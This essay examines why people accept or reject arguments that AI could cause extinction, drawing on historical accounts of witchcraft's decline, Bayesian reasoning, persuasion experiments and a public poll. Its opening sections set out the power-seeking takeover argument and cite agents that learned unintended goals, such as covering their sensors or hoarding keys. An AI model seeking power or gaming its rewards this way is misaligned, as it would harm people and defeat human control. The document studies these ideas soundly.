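# Why people accept or reject arguments about AI risk: argument quality, prior attitudes and the climate of opinion

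## The question, and what each answer predicts

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists have published such arguments since at least 2008, and well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have publicly raised the same concern. The same argument can alarm one listener and seem absurd to another. People who follow the subject often compare positions by p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

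People may react differently to arguments about AI risk because they judge the merits differently, or mostly because of what they and the people around them already believed. The answer affects how much anyone can learn from opinion on the subject. If only good arguments persuade people, then the views of those who have heard the case are some evidence about the risk itself, but if arguments have little effect, those views are mainly evidence about the people who hold them.

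### The argument

A short version of the standard argument has four premises:

1. Developers will build very capable AI, able to outperform people at work that confers power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems may have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Such systems could overpower people if they tried.
4. The safeguards meant to detect or stop them may fail.

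Joseph Carlsmith gave a longer version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with a probability for each step. The argument is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there are strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems, whose goals match what people want, then prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems seek power over people, the problem grows until humanity has lost control altogether, and that loss is an existential catastrophe. Accidents and deliberate misuse are separate worries, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes misaligned goals as the more prominent concern in the literature.

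Small-scale examples support the premise about unintended goals, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recounts several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. The premise about overpowering people rests more on general reasoning. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to.

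Thorstad thinks the argument falls short of showing that AI systems would want to disempower humanity. Its defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He grants that developers may miss some misalignment, but denies that the examples with tomatoes and keys, which come from very simple systems, show misalignment on anything like that scale.

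Argument quality means how well an argument's premises are supported and how well its conclusion follows, regardless of whether one likes the conclusion. Careful readers can disagree about it, as Carlsmith and Thorstad do. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats her conclusion. A researcher therefore cannot simply label the AI risk argument "strong" or "weak" and count everyone who disagrees as biased.

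Looking at the reasons people give is not enough either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about questions such as how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Any of these might be a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. The transcripts cannot establish that, because, as Koçak and colleagues say, the reasoning a speaker expresses may not be the reasoning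 that produced the opinion.

### Two accounts of how people respond

According to the argument-quality account, people judge an argument by how well it supports its conclusion. They may make mistakes or start with different beliefs, but a better argument persuades them more than a worse one, and those who reject the conclusion do so because they find a premise weak.

On the prior-attitudes account, whether people accept an argument depends largely on their prior attitudes, meaning what they already believed, valued or felt about the subject. The collective counterpart is the climate of opinion, the assumptions shared in a group or period that make some claims seem plausible and others absurd before anyone has argued for them. On this account, people use arguments mainly to justify positions they would have taken anyway.

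Either side can use the prior-attitudes account against the other. People worried about AI may say that skeptics dismiss the risk because it sounds like science fiction. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces fear of AI to films made after the atomic bombings of 1945, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Godzilla*, and to a loss of faith in democratic societies' ability to manage themselves. This history could be right about where the fear came from without refuting any of the four premises.

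### Lecky and the decline of belief in witchcraft

The classic statement of the prior-attitudes account is in *History of the Rise and Influence of the Spirit of Rationalism in Europe* (1865), by the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky. Lecky wanted to know why educated Europeans, who had once taken witchcraft for granted, now laughed at it. He distinguished two ways opinion can reverse so completely. In the first, a controversy settles the matter, as with the motion of the earth and the circulation of the blood. Most people cannot prove either, but they know that somebody did. In the second, the "spirit of the age" changes what people find probable, and old beliefs come to seem ridiculous without anyone refuting them.

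Lecky put witchcraft in the latter class, and his main evidence was that the arguments had not changed. Critics could have pointed out at any time that torture produces false confessions, that some cases were frauds and that some accusers acted from malice. The medical study of madness came too late to explain the change. The discovery that the Hebrew word translated "witch" in the biblical law might mean "poisoner" did attract attention, but it left the rest of the supposed evidence untouched. People had stopped believing before they looked into the matter. Disbelief, he wrote, "always precedes, when it does not prevent, examination". It appeared first among freethinkers, then spread through the educated laity, and reached the clergy last.

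He drew the general lesson that arguments are usually symptoms of a change in opinion and seldom its causes, although they may hasten it, and that reasoning that makes little impression in one age can be applauded in the next. But he called it absurd to conclude that reason plays no role.

The historian Carl Becker put the idea more sharply in 1932. According to *Climates of Opinion and Magic Words*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Becker could not follow the logic of Dante or Thomas Aquinas, and concluded that whether arguments win assent "depends less upon the logic that conveys them than upon the climate of opinion". He took the phrase "climate of opinion" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, but Rees, in *Joseph Glanvill and Some Restoration Climates of Opinions*, finds it in a 1661 book by Glanvill, an English clergyman.

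Later historians have largely agreed with Lecky's observation about the arguments. Keith Thomas wrote in 1971 that the standard arguments for and against witchcraft had "hardly changed at all" while educated opinion shifted. Michael Hunter argues in *The Decline of Magic* (2020) that the Enlightenment rejected magic for bad reasons. Reginald Scot's sarcastic attack on witch beliefs, published in 1584, did not find an audience at first, but John Wagstaffe's, published in 1669, did. Jan Machielsen, reviewing Hunter's book in *Reviews in History*, finds almost nothing in Wagstaffe that Scot had not already written.

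Saying there were no new arguments at all would be an overstatement, though. Wagstaffe traced belief in witches to pagan fables that had crept into Christianity, and Pfeffer (2021), in *The Contribution of the Early Modern Humanities to "Disenchantment"*, argues that histories of this kind were a powerful new argumentative strategy. The origin of a belief does not show that it is false, but many readers believed in witches because they thought scripture required it, and for them a pagan origin took away a reason for the belief. Pfeffer offers this as only part of the explanation.

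Historians agree less about what made people skeptical of witchcraft instead. Machielsen (2021), in *Bad Reasons*, thinks educated men came to define themselves against the credulity of the poor, especially old women, and that skepticism then spread partly because it was popular among their peers. Hunter thinks this disdain was a by-product of disbelief, not a cause. History Today's *Witch-Hunting in Early Modern Europe* points to the authorities' experience of the effects of witch-hunts. If that is right, officials were learning from evidence after all, although the evidence was more about the trials than the devil. Peter Marshall, in History Today's *The Magic is Gone*, thinks no one has yet explained why old arguments suddenly became compelling.

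One episode shows how hard such cases are to interpret. In the early 1660s a drumming spirit supposedly haunted a house at Tedworth in Wiltshire, and many gentlemen came to investigate. Hunter, quoted in a review in Origins, concludes that "a predisposition to believe or to disbelieve" governed people's responses, since no decisive evidence emerged. Yet Glanvill, who visited, reported in a letter of January 1663 that some followers of the materialist philosopher Thomas Hobbes had gone there and come away convinced. Glanvill was hardly a neutral witness, but if he was right, a few people changed their minds against their predisposition because of what turned out to be poor evidence.

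The history of witchcraft shows that educated opinion can reverse itself on a major question without a decisive new argument, so opinion on AI risk could do the same. It doesn't show how any individual would have responded to a better argument, because nobody ran that comparison. It also gives no reason to think that such a change leads to error, since the people who laughed at witchcraft without examining it were correct.

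### Three things inside a "prior attitude"

Lecky's account, like many later ones, does not separate several influences that should be judged differently. Suppose three people each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, hear the AI risk argument, and barely change their estimates.

An engineer who has spent years watching AI projects fall short of their promises has based her starting view on evidence. She may have drawn the wrong lesson from it, but she isn't being unreasonable when she weighs a new argument against what she already knows. The same is true of a superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, who has seen many predictions of disaster fail.

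Another of the three has a motive for resisting the argument, because he has built a career on AI and does not want to think that it endangers anyone. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by how strong it is. Psychologists have looked for it in many other disputes. Motives can also push people toward alarming conclusions. Lecky's list of influences on belief includes the "love of singularity" and the ambition to seem cleverer than other people, either of which could make an unusual opinion attractive.

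The remaining listener distrusts the people making the argument and suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound impressive. Her reaction depends on her trust in sources, which may be well or badly placed. In politics, such trust often works through an elite cue, a signal from a party leader, expert or other trusted figure about what to think on an issue.

These three people would look identical in a survey that recorded only their prior opinions, but only the man with the career to protect is clearly reasoning badly.

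### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between a low starting point and a biased response exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the argument for AI risk deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that an argument this good is three times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it is not. Two people hear it for the first time, and both give it that weight.

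| | Skeptical listener | Worried listener |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 1% | 30% |
| Odds before | 1 to 99 | 3 to 7 |
| Odds after | 3 to 99 | 9 to 7 |
| Probability after | 2.9% | 56% |
| Change in percentage points | 1.9 | 26 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The two listeners gave the argument the same weight, as the bottom row shows in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of a claim, a scale on which the same evidence moves everyone by the same amount. With natural logarithms, a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10 to anyone's log-odds, wherever that person starts, so the gap between the two listeners is 3.75 both before and after the argument. In percentage points, the worried listener moved about fourteen times as far and the gap grew from 29 to 53, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the argument had polarized them.

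The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the worried listener had given the argument a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which is close to ignoring it, he would have moved from 30% to 32%, gaining about as many points as the skeptic who gave it full weight. A skeptic who ignored the argument would have stayed at 1%, less than two points below the one who took it seriously, and a survey that asks for rough percentages could easily miss that difference.

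A lasting gap between two people therefore does not by itself show that either is biased. Two further arguments, each as strong as the original and independent of the others, would bring the skeptic only to 21%, and it would take a third to pass the 30% at which the worried listener began. Lecky came close to this point without mathematics when he wrote that if his contemporaries had thought witchcraft probable, a hundredth of the existing evidence would have put it beyond doubt. People with very low starting odds can behave this way while still weighing the evidence, so even his example fits the argument-quality account better than he supposed.

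The example also assumes that a ratio of 3 is correct for both listeners, which might not be true. Someone who already knew the argument should not change their estimate on hearing it again. The right ratio can also depend on the speaker. If an expert would issue a warning with probability 60% when a danger is real and 20% when it is not, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a publicist would issue it with probability 90% in either case, the ratio is 1 and the warning carries no information. The speaker matters less to a listener who can check the premises, but few people can check a claim about how AI systems learn goals.

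Doubt about one premise can also limit the effect of evidence for another. A prerequisite belief is one that a person must hold before a larger conclusion about risk can seem likely, such as the belief that human-level AI will be built. Since the probabilities of the premises multiply, even excellent evidence that AI systems acquire unintended goals will barely change the p(doom) of a person who thinks that nobody will ever build a powerful one. Lecky's account of witchcraft fits this pattern too. He thought that people stopped believing in witchcraft as they came to doubt that evil spirits were at work in the world.

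### What each account predicts

The most direct test compares sound arguments with flawed ones. The argument-quality account predicts that a sound argument will move readers further than a dummy argument, which is presented as support for the same conclusion but gives no real support. It also predicts that readers will rate a bad argument lower even when they already believe its conclusion. The prior-attitudes account predicts that the two texts will have similar effects and that readers will rate each one by whether they like its conclusion. Researchers need to measure the difference in log-odds, or at least compare people with similar starting points. They also need to allow for readers inferring, even from an empty text, that somebody considers the subject worth worrying about.

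An experimenter can also give two groups the same passage but tell one that an AI safety researcher wrote it and the other that a technology executive did. The name should matter little if readers respond to argument quality, at least for claims they can assess themselves, but it may matter more than the content if they respond from prior attitudes. A warning from the expert in the example above is worth more than one from the publicist, so a large effect would not prove that readers are irrational. Stronger evidence would be that readers could no longer tell a sound argument from a dummy when both carried a name they disliked.

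How long a change of mind lasts is a weaker test. A person who has understood an argument and accepted its premises should still be persuaded weeks later, unless they have since met a good counterargument. A person who was only briefly moved should drift back toward the opinions of friends and colleagues. But people also forget sound arguments, and a change produced by social pressure can last for decades if the pressure does. So fading is some evidence against the argument-quality account, and persistence is only slight evidence for it.

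The accounts also differ about when beliefs change. If argument quality matters most, people should change their minds soon after meeting a new argument or piece of evidence. If the climate of opinion matters more, they may know an argument for years without being persuaded and then accept it when their colleagues do, much as Wagstaffe's readers accepted arguments that Scot's readers had ignored. These patterns are unusually hard to separate with AI, because a striking new system is evidence that very capable AI will be built and also changes what people can say about AI at work without embarrassment. The most informative cases are people who already knew the arguments well and changed their minds later, if we can find out what else had changed for them by then.

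## Experiments on other disputed subjects

Researchers tested both accounts on subjects such as the death penalty, gun control and university exams long before testing them on AI risk. The best-known early experiments seemed to show that people keep their opinions after reading evidence on both sides, and may even hold them more firmly. In later experiments with better comparison groups, most people shifted their opinions slightly toward whatever view the evidence they read supported.

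### The death penalty, guns and affirmative action

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the classic experiment on prior attitudes in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. They varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

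On a scale from −8 to 8, students rated how well the researchers had done each study. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and find fault with evidence that does not. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence had apparently made the two groups' views more opposed, an effect known as attitude polarization.

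The finding of biased ratings has held up well, but the finding of polarization has not. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. A person who dislikes the death penalty may answer such a question by restating that view. Every student also read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Even in the 1979 experiment, both groups said they had moved toward each study's result when they had seen only the headline result. They diverged after reading the details and criticisms.

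Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence polarizes people, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and found the same biased ratings and even larger self-reported shifts. But they also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, and when they compared these groups, they found that both supporters and opponents had moved toward the evidence they read. In their experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, they also found no backlash, meaning no shift away from the conclusion the evidence supported.

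Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that experiments had failed to find polarization because their materials were too bland. They gave two groups of students at Stony Brook University (126 and 136 people) real interest groups' arguments about gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students were told to set their feelings aside and rate four arguments on each side. Those who had strong views or knew a lot about politics rated their own side's arguments as stronger, although the two sets had scored about equally in pretests. In another task, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from, and tended to choose their own side's. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes became more extreme, especially among the most committed and knowledgeable students.

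Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, accepts the findings about how people rated and chose arguments, but not the finding that their attitudes polarized. If supporters of gun control mostly read arguments for it, and opponents mostly read arguments against it, each group may have moved toward what it read. This can't explain polarization in the rating task, because everyone read the same eight arguments. But that task had no comparison group who answered the attitude questions twice without reading anything in between, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

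### Strong and weak arguments

The main early evidence for the argument-quality account comes from experiments that varied the quality of the argument. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students at the University of Missouri a speech proposing that seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard eight strong arguments that relied on statistics, such as a claim that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The others heard eight weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a claim that a friend of the speech's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

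The experimenters also varied the source and the stakes. They told half of the students that the speech was based on a report by a high school class, and the other half that the report came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. They also told half that the exam might begin the following year, when it could affect them, and the rest that it might begin in ten years.

Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones overall, and the difference was larger when the exam might begin the next year. The source made a statistically significant difference only when the exam was ten years away. Argument quality also affected what students thought of the speaker. On an 11-point scale, they rated his qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The source affected these ratings less, with averages of 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the high school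 class. Trust in a source is therefore partly a response to the argument, and a researcher who measures trust only after people have heard the argument could mistake an effect of the argument for a cause of their reaction.

Petty and Cacioppo explained such results with the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people think an argument through mostly when the subject matters to them and they are able to follow it. Otherwise they rely on cues that take little thought, such as the speaker's expertise. Attitude changes that come from thinking an argument through tend to last longer and to predict behavior better. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar result in an advertising experiment, reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Argument quality mattered more to people with a stake in the product, and whether the endorser was a sports celebrity or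 an ordinary citizen mattered more to people without one.

These experiments support the argument-quality account less than they seem to. The experimenters chose as "strong" the arguments that had produced mostly favorable thoughts in a pretest, and as "weak" those that had produced mostly objections. The results therefore show that students who are paying attention agree with other students about which arguments are convincing, but not that they can recognize which conclusions follow from the arguments. People also hadn't spent years taking sides about the exam, so the experiments couldn't show whether argument quality still matters to people who have done so on a subject.

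### Opposed groups that move together

In one experiment on people who had already taken sides, Coppock and two colleagues showed some participants a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%, then asked all participants how much they favored a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. Without the article, Republicans favored it more than Democrats did, by over a point in an online sample of about 1,000 people and by about 2.5 points among policy professionals. But the article raised support among Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point.

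Most effects in this research are smaller. Coppock estimates the typical effect at about five percentage points, with between a third and a half of it remaining after ten days. The published book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022), describes backlash as rare to nonexistent. The two sides do not converge either, because the gap between them remains when both move the same distance in the same direction.

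This is strong evidence against the idea that people routinely reject arguments from the other side, but much weaker evidence that argument quality matters. Coppock himself describes Paul's article as lacking strong evidence for its claims, yet it persuaded people. The experiment had no dummy argument for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of Paul's reasons from the effect of reading a thousand words in favor of a flat tax. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), where Coppock and colleagues discuss the book, Diana Mutz recalled older studies in which longer messages persuaded people more than short ones that said the same thing.

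Other critics in that discussion pointed out that motivated reasoning need not produce backlash. Andrew Little thought it would often only weaken the effect of unwelcome information, and might explain why opposed groups do not converge. John Sides and Eunji Kim noted that most political messages come with a cue from political elites or some other sign of which group favors them, and Coppock had deliberately left such cues out. His results therefore show how information can affect people when they read it without these cues, which may be uncommon outside an experiment.

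Participants may also have shown no backlash because they did not care enough about the flat tax or the minimum wage. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) addressed this by asking people to name a political issue they cared about deeply and having the language model GPT-3 write arguments about their position on it. In the first of five experiments, with 1,782 usable participants, average certainty was 97 out of 100. The share of dismissive comments was about 9% among people who read only arguments on their own side and 25% among those who read only opposing ones, but the opposing arguments did not harden people's attitudes. In the third experiment, a passionate but civil paragraph against a person's position reduced their agreement with that position by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

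Velez and Liu did find polarization when they told the model to attack what the person had said. Someone who favored free public college, for example, read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". In the fourth experiment, hostile paragraphs made people slightly more willing to defend their position and to make sacrifices for it. The fifth experiment again found more willingness to make sacrifices, but not to defend the position, and a civil argument made people less willing to defend it. The hostile and civil texts differed in tone and in some of their wording, so the experiment doesn't show which of these people reacted to, but it suggests that backlash is more often a response to an insult than to a counterargument.

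A large study of political differences points to the same conclusion. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), psychologists who disagreed designed the study together. Some thought conservatives were more rigid than liberals, some expected no difference, and others expected rigidity at both extremes. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and could agree on only one, how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

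The two studies had 6,181 participants. Each person rated the accuracy of statements such as "The U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents than under Republican presidents", or a matching statement that favored Republicans. They then read that university research supported the statement, and rated it again. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% moved toward the evidence and between 11% and 25% moved away from it. A difference of one standard deviation in ideology was associated with a difference of about one point in how far people moved, on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference for extremism was at most about 1.5 points.

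The collaborators agree on how small these differences are, but expect other scholars to disagree about whether they support the view that conservatives are more rigid. Their choice of sources matters more here. They used only sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and the two groups responded almost identically. The study did not test partisan sources, so it cannot show that equal trust was the reason. It also had no control group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, and some people may have changed their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

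### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

Most of these effects are small, but people read the arguments in only a few minutes and could not question them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tried something closer to a real discussion in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain what convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Belief changed much less in a comparison group that talked with the model about something else.

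Follow-up experiments suggest that the content of the replies accounted for most of the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using factual evidence. This supports the argument-quality account much better than parallel movement does, because it compares conversations with and without evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and belief fell by a similar amount.

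People can be persuaded by evidence without being able to tell whether it is good. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had a model argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against the theories. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracies. People seem to have responded to what looked like evidence, and true claims had an advantage only when the model was kept from making false ones.

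### Distrust of a source or motivated reasoning?

Even when people resist an argument, the reason is often unclear, as James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). Someone who wants the right answer but distrusts climate scientists will reject their reports, and so will someone who trusts the scientists but does not want the reports to be true. Researchers who record only the rejection cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

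Coppock gives the example of a climate skeptic who thinks that scientists would report warming almost as readily if it were not real. For this skeptic, a new report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the publicist's warning in the previous section, so it barely changes the skeptic's belief. The skeptic is badly wrong about scientists, but this reasoning does not depend on any wish or fear.

Biased assimilation can also arise without motivated reasoning. Another of Coppock's skeptics thinks that only 5% of studies are any good, and that a good study would have a 1% chance of finding warming and a bad one a 95% chance. If a study reports warming, the probability that it is good falls to about 0.05%, while a report of no warming raises it to 51%. The skeptic is judging the study by its conclusion, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that showed 40°C in a snowstorm.

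An experimenter can distinguish distrust of a source from biased assimilation by keeping the source the same and reversing the conclusion. Someone who distrusts the source will give its report little weight whatever it concludes, while someone showing biased assimilation will accept the report only when it agrees with them. Biased assimilation may come from a confident prior belief or from a motive. The 1979 death penalty experiment could not separate these causes, because its participants differed both in what they believed about deterrence and in what they wanted to be true.

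### What should carry over to AI risk

The biased ratings are the most reliable finding in this literature, and there is no obvious reason AI risk should be an exception. People who doubt the conclusion of an argument about AI risk will probably rate the argument as weaker than people who accept the conclusion do. But Velez and Liu's participants disparaged opposing arguments without hardening their own views, so a low rating is poor evidence that an argument had no effect. Backlash should be rare if the argument is civil. It might be more common among AI researchers who take the argument as an accusation against their work, but none of these experiments tested that.

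Many people have weak attitudes about AI risk, which should make their answers easier to change and less stable over time. Velez and Liu also asked people about issues on which they had no strong opinion, and 16% said they had formed their view during the survey. A week later, about 44% agreed with their position as strongly as before, compared with 81% for the issues they cared about most. An experiment on AI risk could therefore produce a sizable effect that mostly fades within a month.

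The elaboration likelihood model suggests that the public and AI researchers will respond differently to arguments about AI risk. An AI catastrophe probably seems about as remote to most people as an exam that begins in ten years, so they may pay more attention to who is speaking than to the premises. Researchers have more reason and ability to examine the argument, but they also have more at stake in the answer. The exam experiments do not show how the people best able to judge an argument respond when they also have a motive to reject it.

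The results on conspiracy theories are the hardest to apply to AI risk. People can check the claim that jet fuel cannot weaken steel, and GPT-4 Turbo could answer believers with facts. But the central premises of the AI risk argument concern systems that nobody has built, so listeners have to rely more on general reasoning and on whom they trust. This will make distrust and motivated reasoning even harder to tell apart.

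In other fields, researchers can try to reduce the influence of motives by paying people for correct answers. Coppock notes that this makes answers about political facts more accurate, though it may work simply by making people try harder. Researchers can't pay people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money. They can pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test, but they then have to assume that people reason about those events as they do about a catastrophe.

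## Ten arguments and a dummy argument shown to the American public

In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, and Nathan Young polled Americans on ten AI risk arguments and one dummy argument. The ten arguments came from a list they had published that August, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), which states each argument in two to four numbered claims. Grace and Young wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public.

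About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes the procedure. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would drive humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The dummy argument had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

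| Text | What it argues | Approximate place for raising p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about futures that most others would find catastrophic | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Top three |
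| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans | Middle three |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will have goals at odds with human welfare and the competence to achieve them | Middle three |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle three |
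| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | Bottom five |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce outcomes that nobody wants | Bottom five |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects raise the chance of large risks | Bottom five |
| Dummy argument | AI may contribute a lot to music production | Third from last |
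| Expert opinion | Typical experts give a substantial probability, such as 5%, to extinction or something similar | Last |

Before reading anything, people gave an average p(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

The average rise of 1.3 points was tiny, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 for someone who starts at 24%. With a ratio of 3, as in the earlier worked example, that person would have gone to 49%, and someone who starts at 11% would have gone to 27%. It isn't certain that the texts raised estimates. The percentages imply that roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur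 about 7% of the time.

The texts were short summaries that stated premises with almost no support, so these numbers don't clearly favor the prior-attitudes account. A reader who cared only about argument quality could reasonably have answered "maybe" and kept the same estimate. Some participants had presumably also heard the arguments before. The poll is good evidence that a few sentences seldom change what people say about p(doom), but a longer argument with evidence for each step might change it more often.

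### Could readers tell the dummy from the real arguments?

The dummy ranked third of the eleven texts for how compelling it was, which Grace called "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can recognize an argument as better than random noise. But participants rated how compelling each argument was, not how well it supported the conclusion that AI threatens humanity. Someone who read that AI will contribute to music production might have found that convincing and still seen no danger in it. The average scores also all fell between 2 and 3, so a text could rank high without scoring much above the others.

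The changes in p(doom) are a better test. By that measure, the dummy argument ranked third from last, much as the argument-quality account predicts. This is weak evidence, because the dummy would rank in the bottom three 27% of the time even if all eleven texts were equally persuasive.

With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one. At the overall rates, about nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so two or three people could move an argument several places in the table. The poll therefore cannot show whether readers distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

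The order of the whole list is the poll's best sign that readers responded to quality. Apart from the dummy, Grace and Young thought least of the arguments from black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics, and Grace reports that these three and the dummy did "roughly worst". If all three finished in the bottom four of the ten real arguments, as her description suggests, luck alone would produce that result about one time in thirty. However, Grace and Young did not publish their own ranking beforehand, and the argument from expert opinion did worse than any of the three.

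Familiarity may also explain why some arguments ranked highest. The three most effective arguments describe people with too much power, dangerous inventions and events that get out of hand, all familiar from history. The next three describe AI systems that rival or replace human decision-makers, which readers have to imagine. Readers may have preferred the familiar arguments because their premises are better supported, or because they already thought badly of people and had no settled view about machines. The poll did not measure participants' beliefs about people or machines, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

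Grace found many combinations of ratings, probabilities and comments confusing. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, explaining that some expect AI to turn out badly but "most people feels that it is going to a good aspect". This person may have been responding to the climate of opinion, since the reason they gave was what other people think, but a single answer like this is weak evidence.

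### The experts' 5%

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, which surprised Grace because people so often appeal to experts in public when they defend concern about AI. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that typical experts assign to extinction or similar disempowerment, while the median participant had started at 11%. As a reader of Grace's post suggested, people may have lowered their answers toward the experts' number, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the public distrusts experts.

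Suppose three people read that experts say 5%, and each moves halfway toward that figure. The person who starts at 1% rises to 3%, the one at 11% falls to 8%, and the one at 24% falls to 14.5%. All three have deferred to the experts equally, but a count of who went up or down would show one success and two failures. If this is what happened, the argument did badly because people trusted its source.

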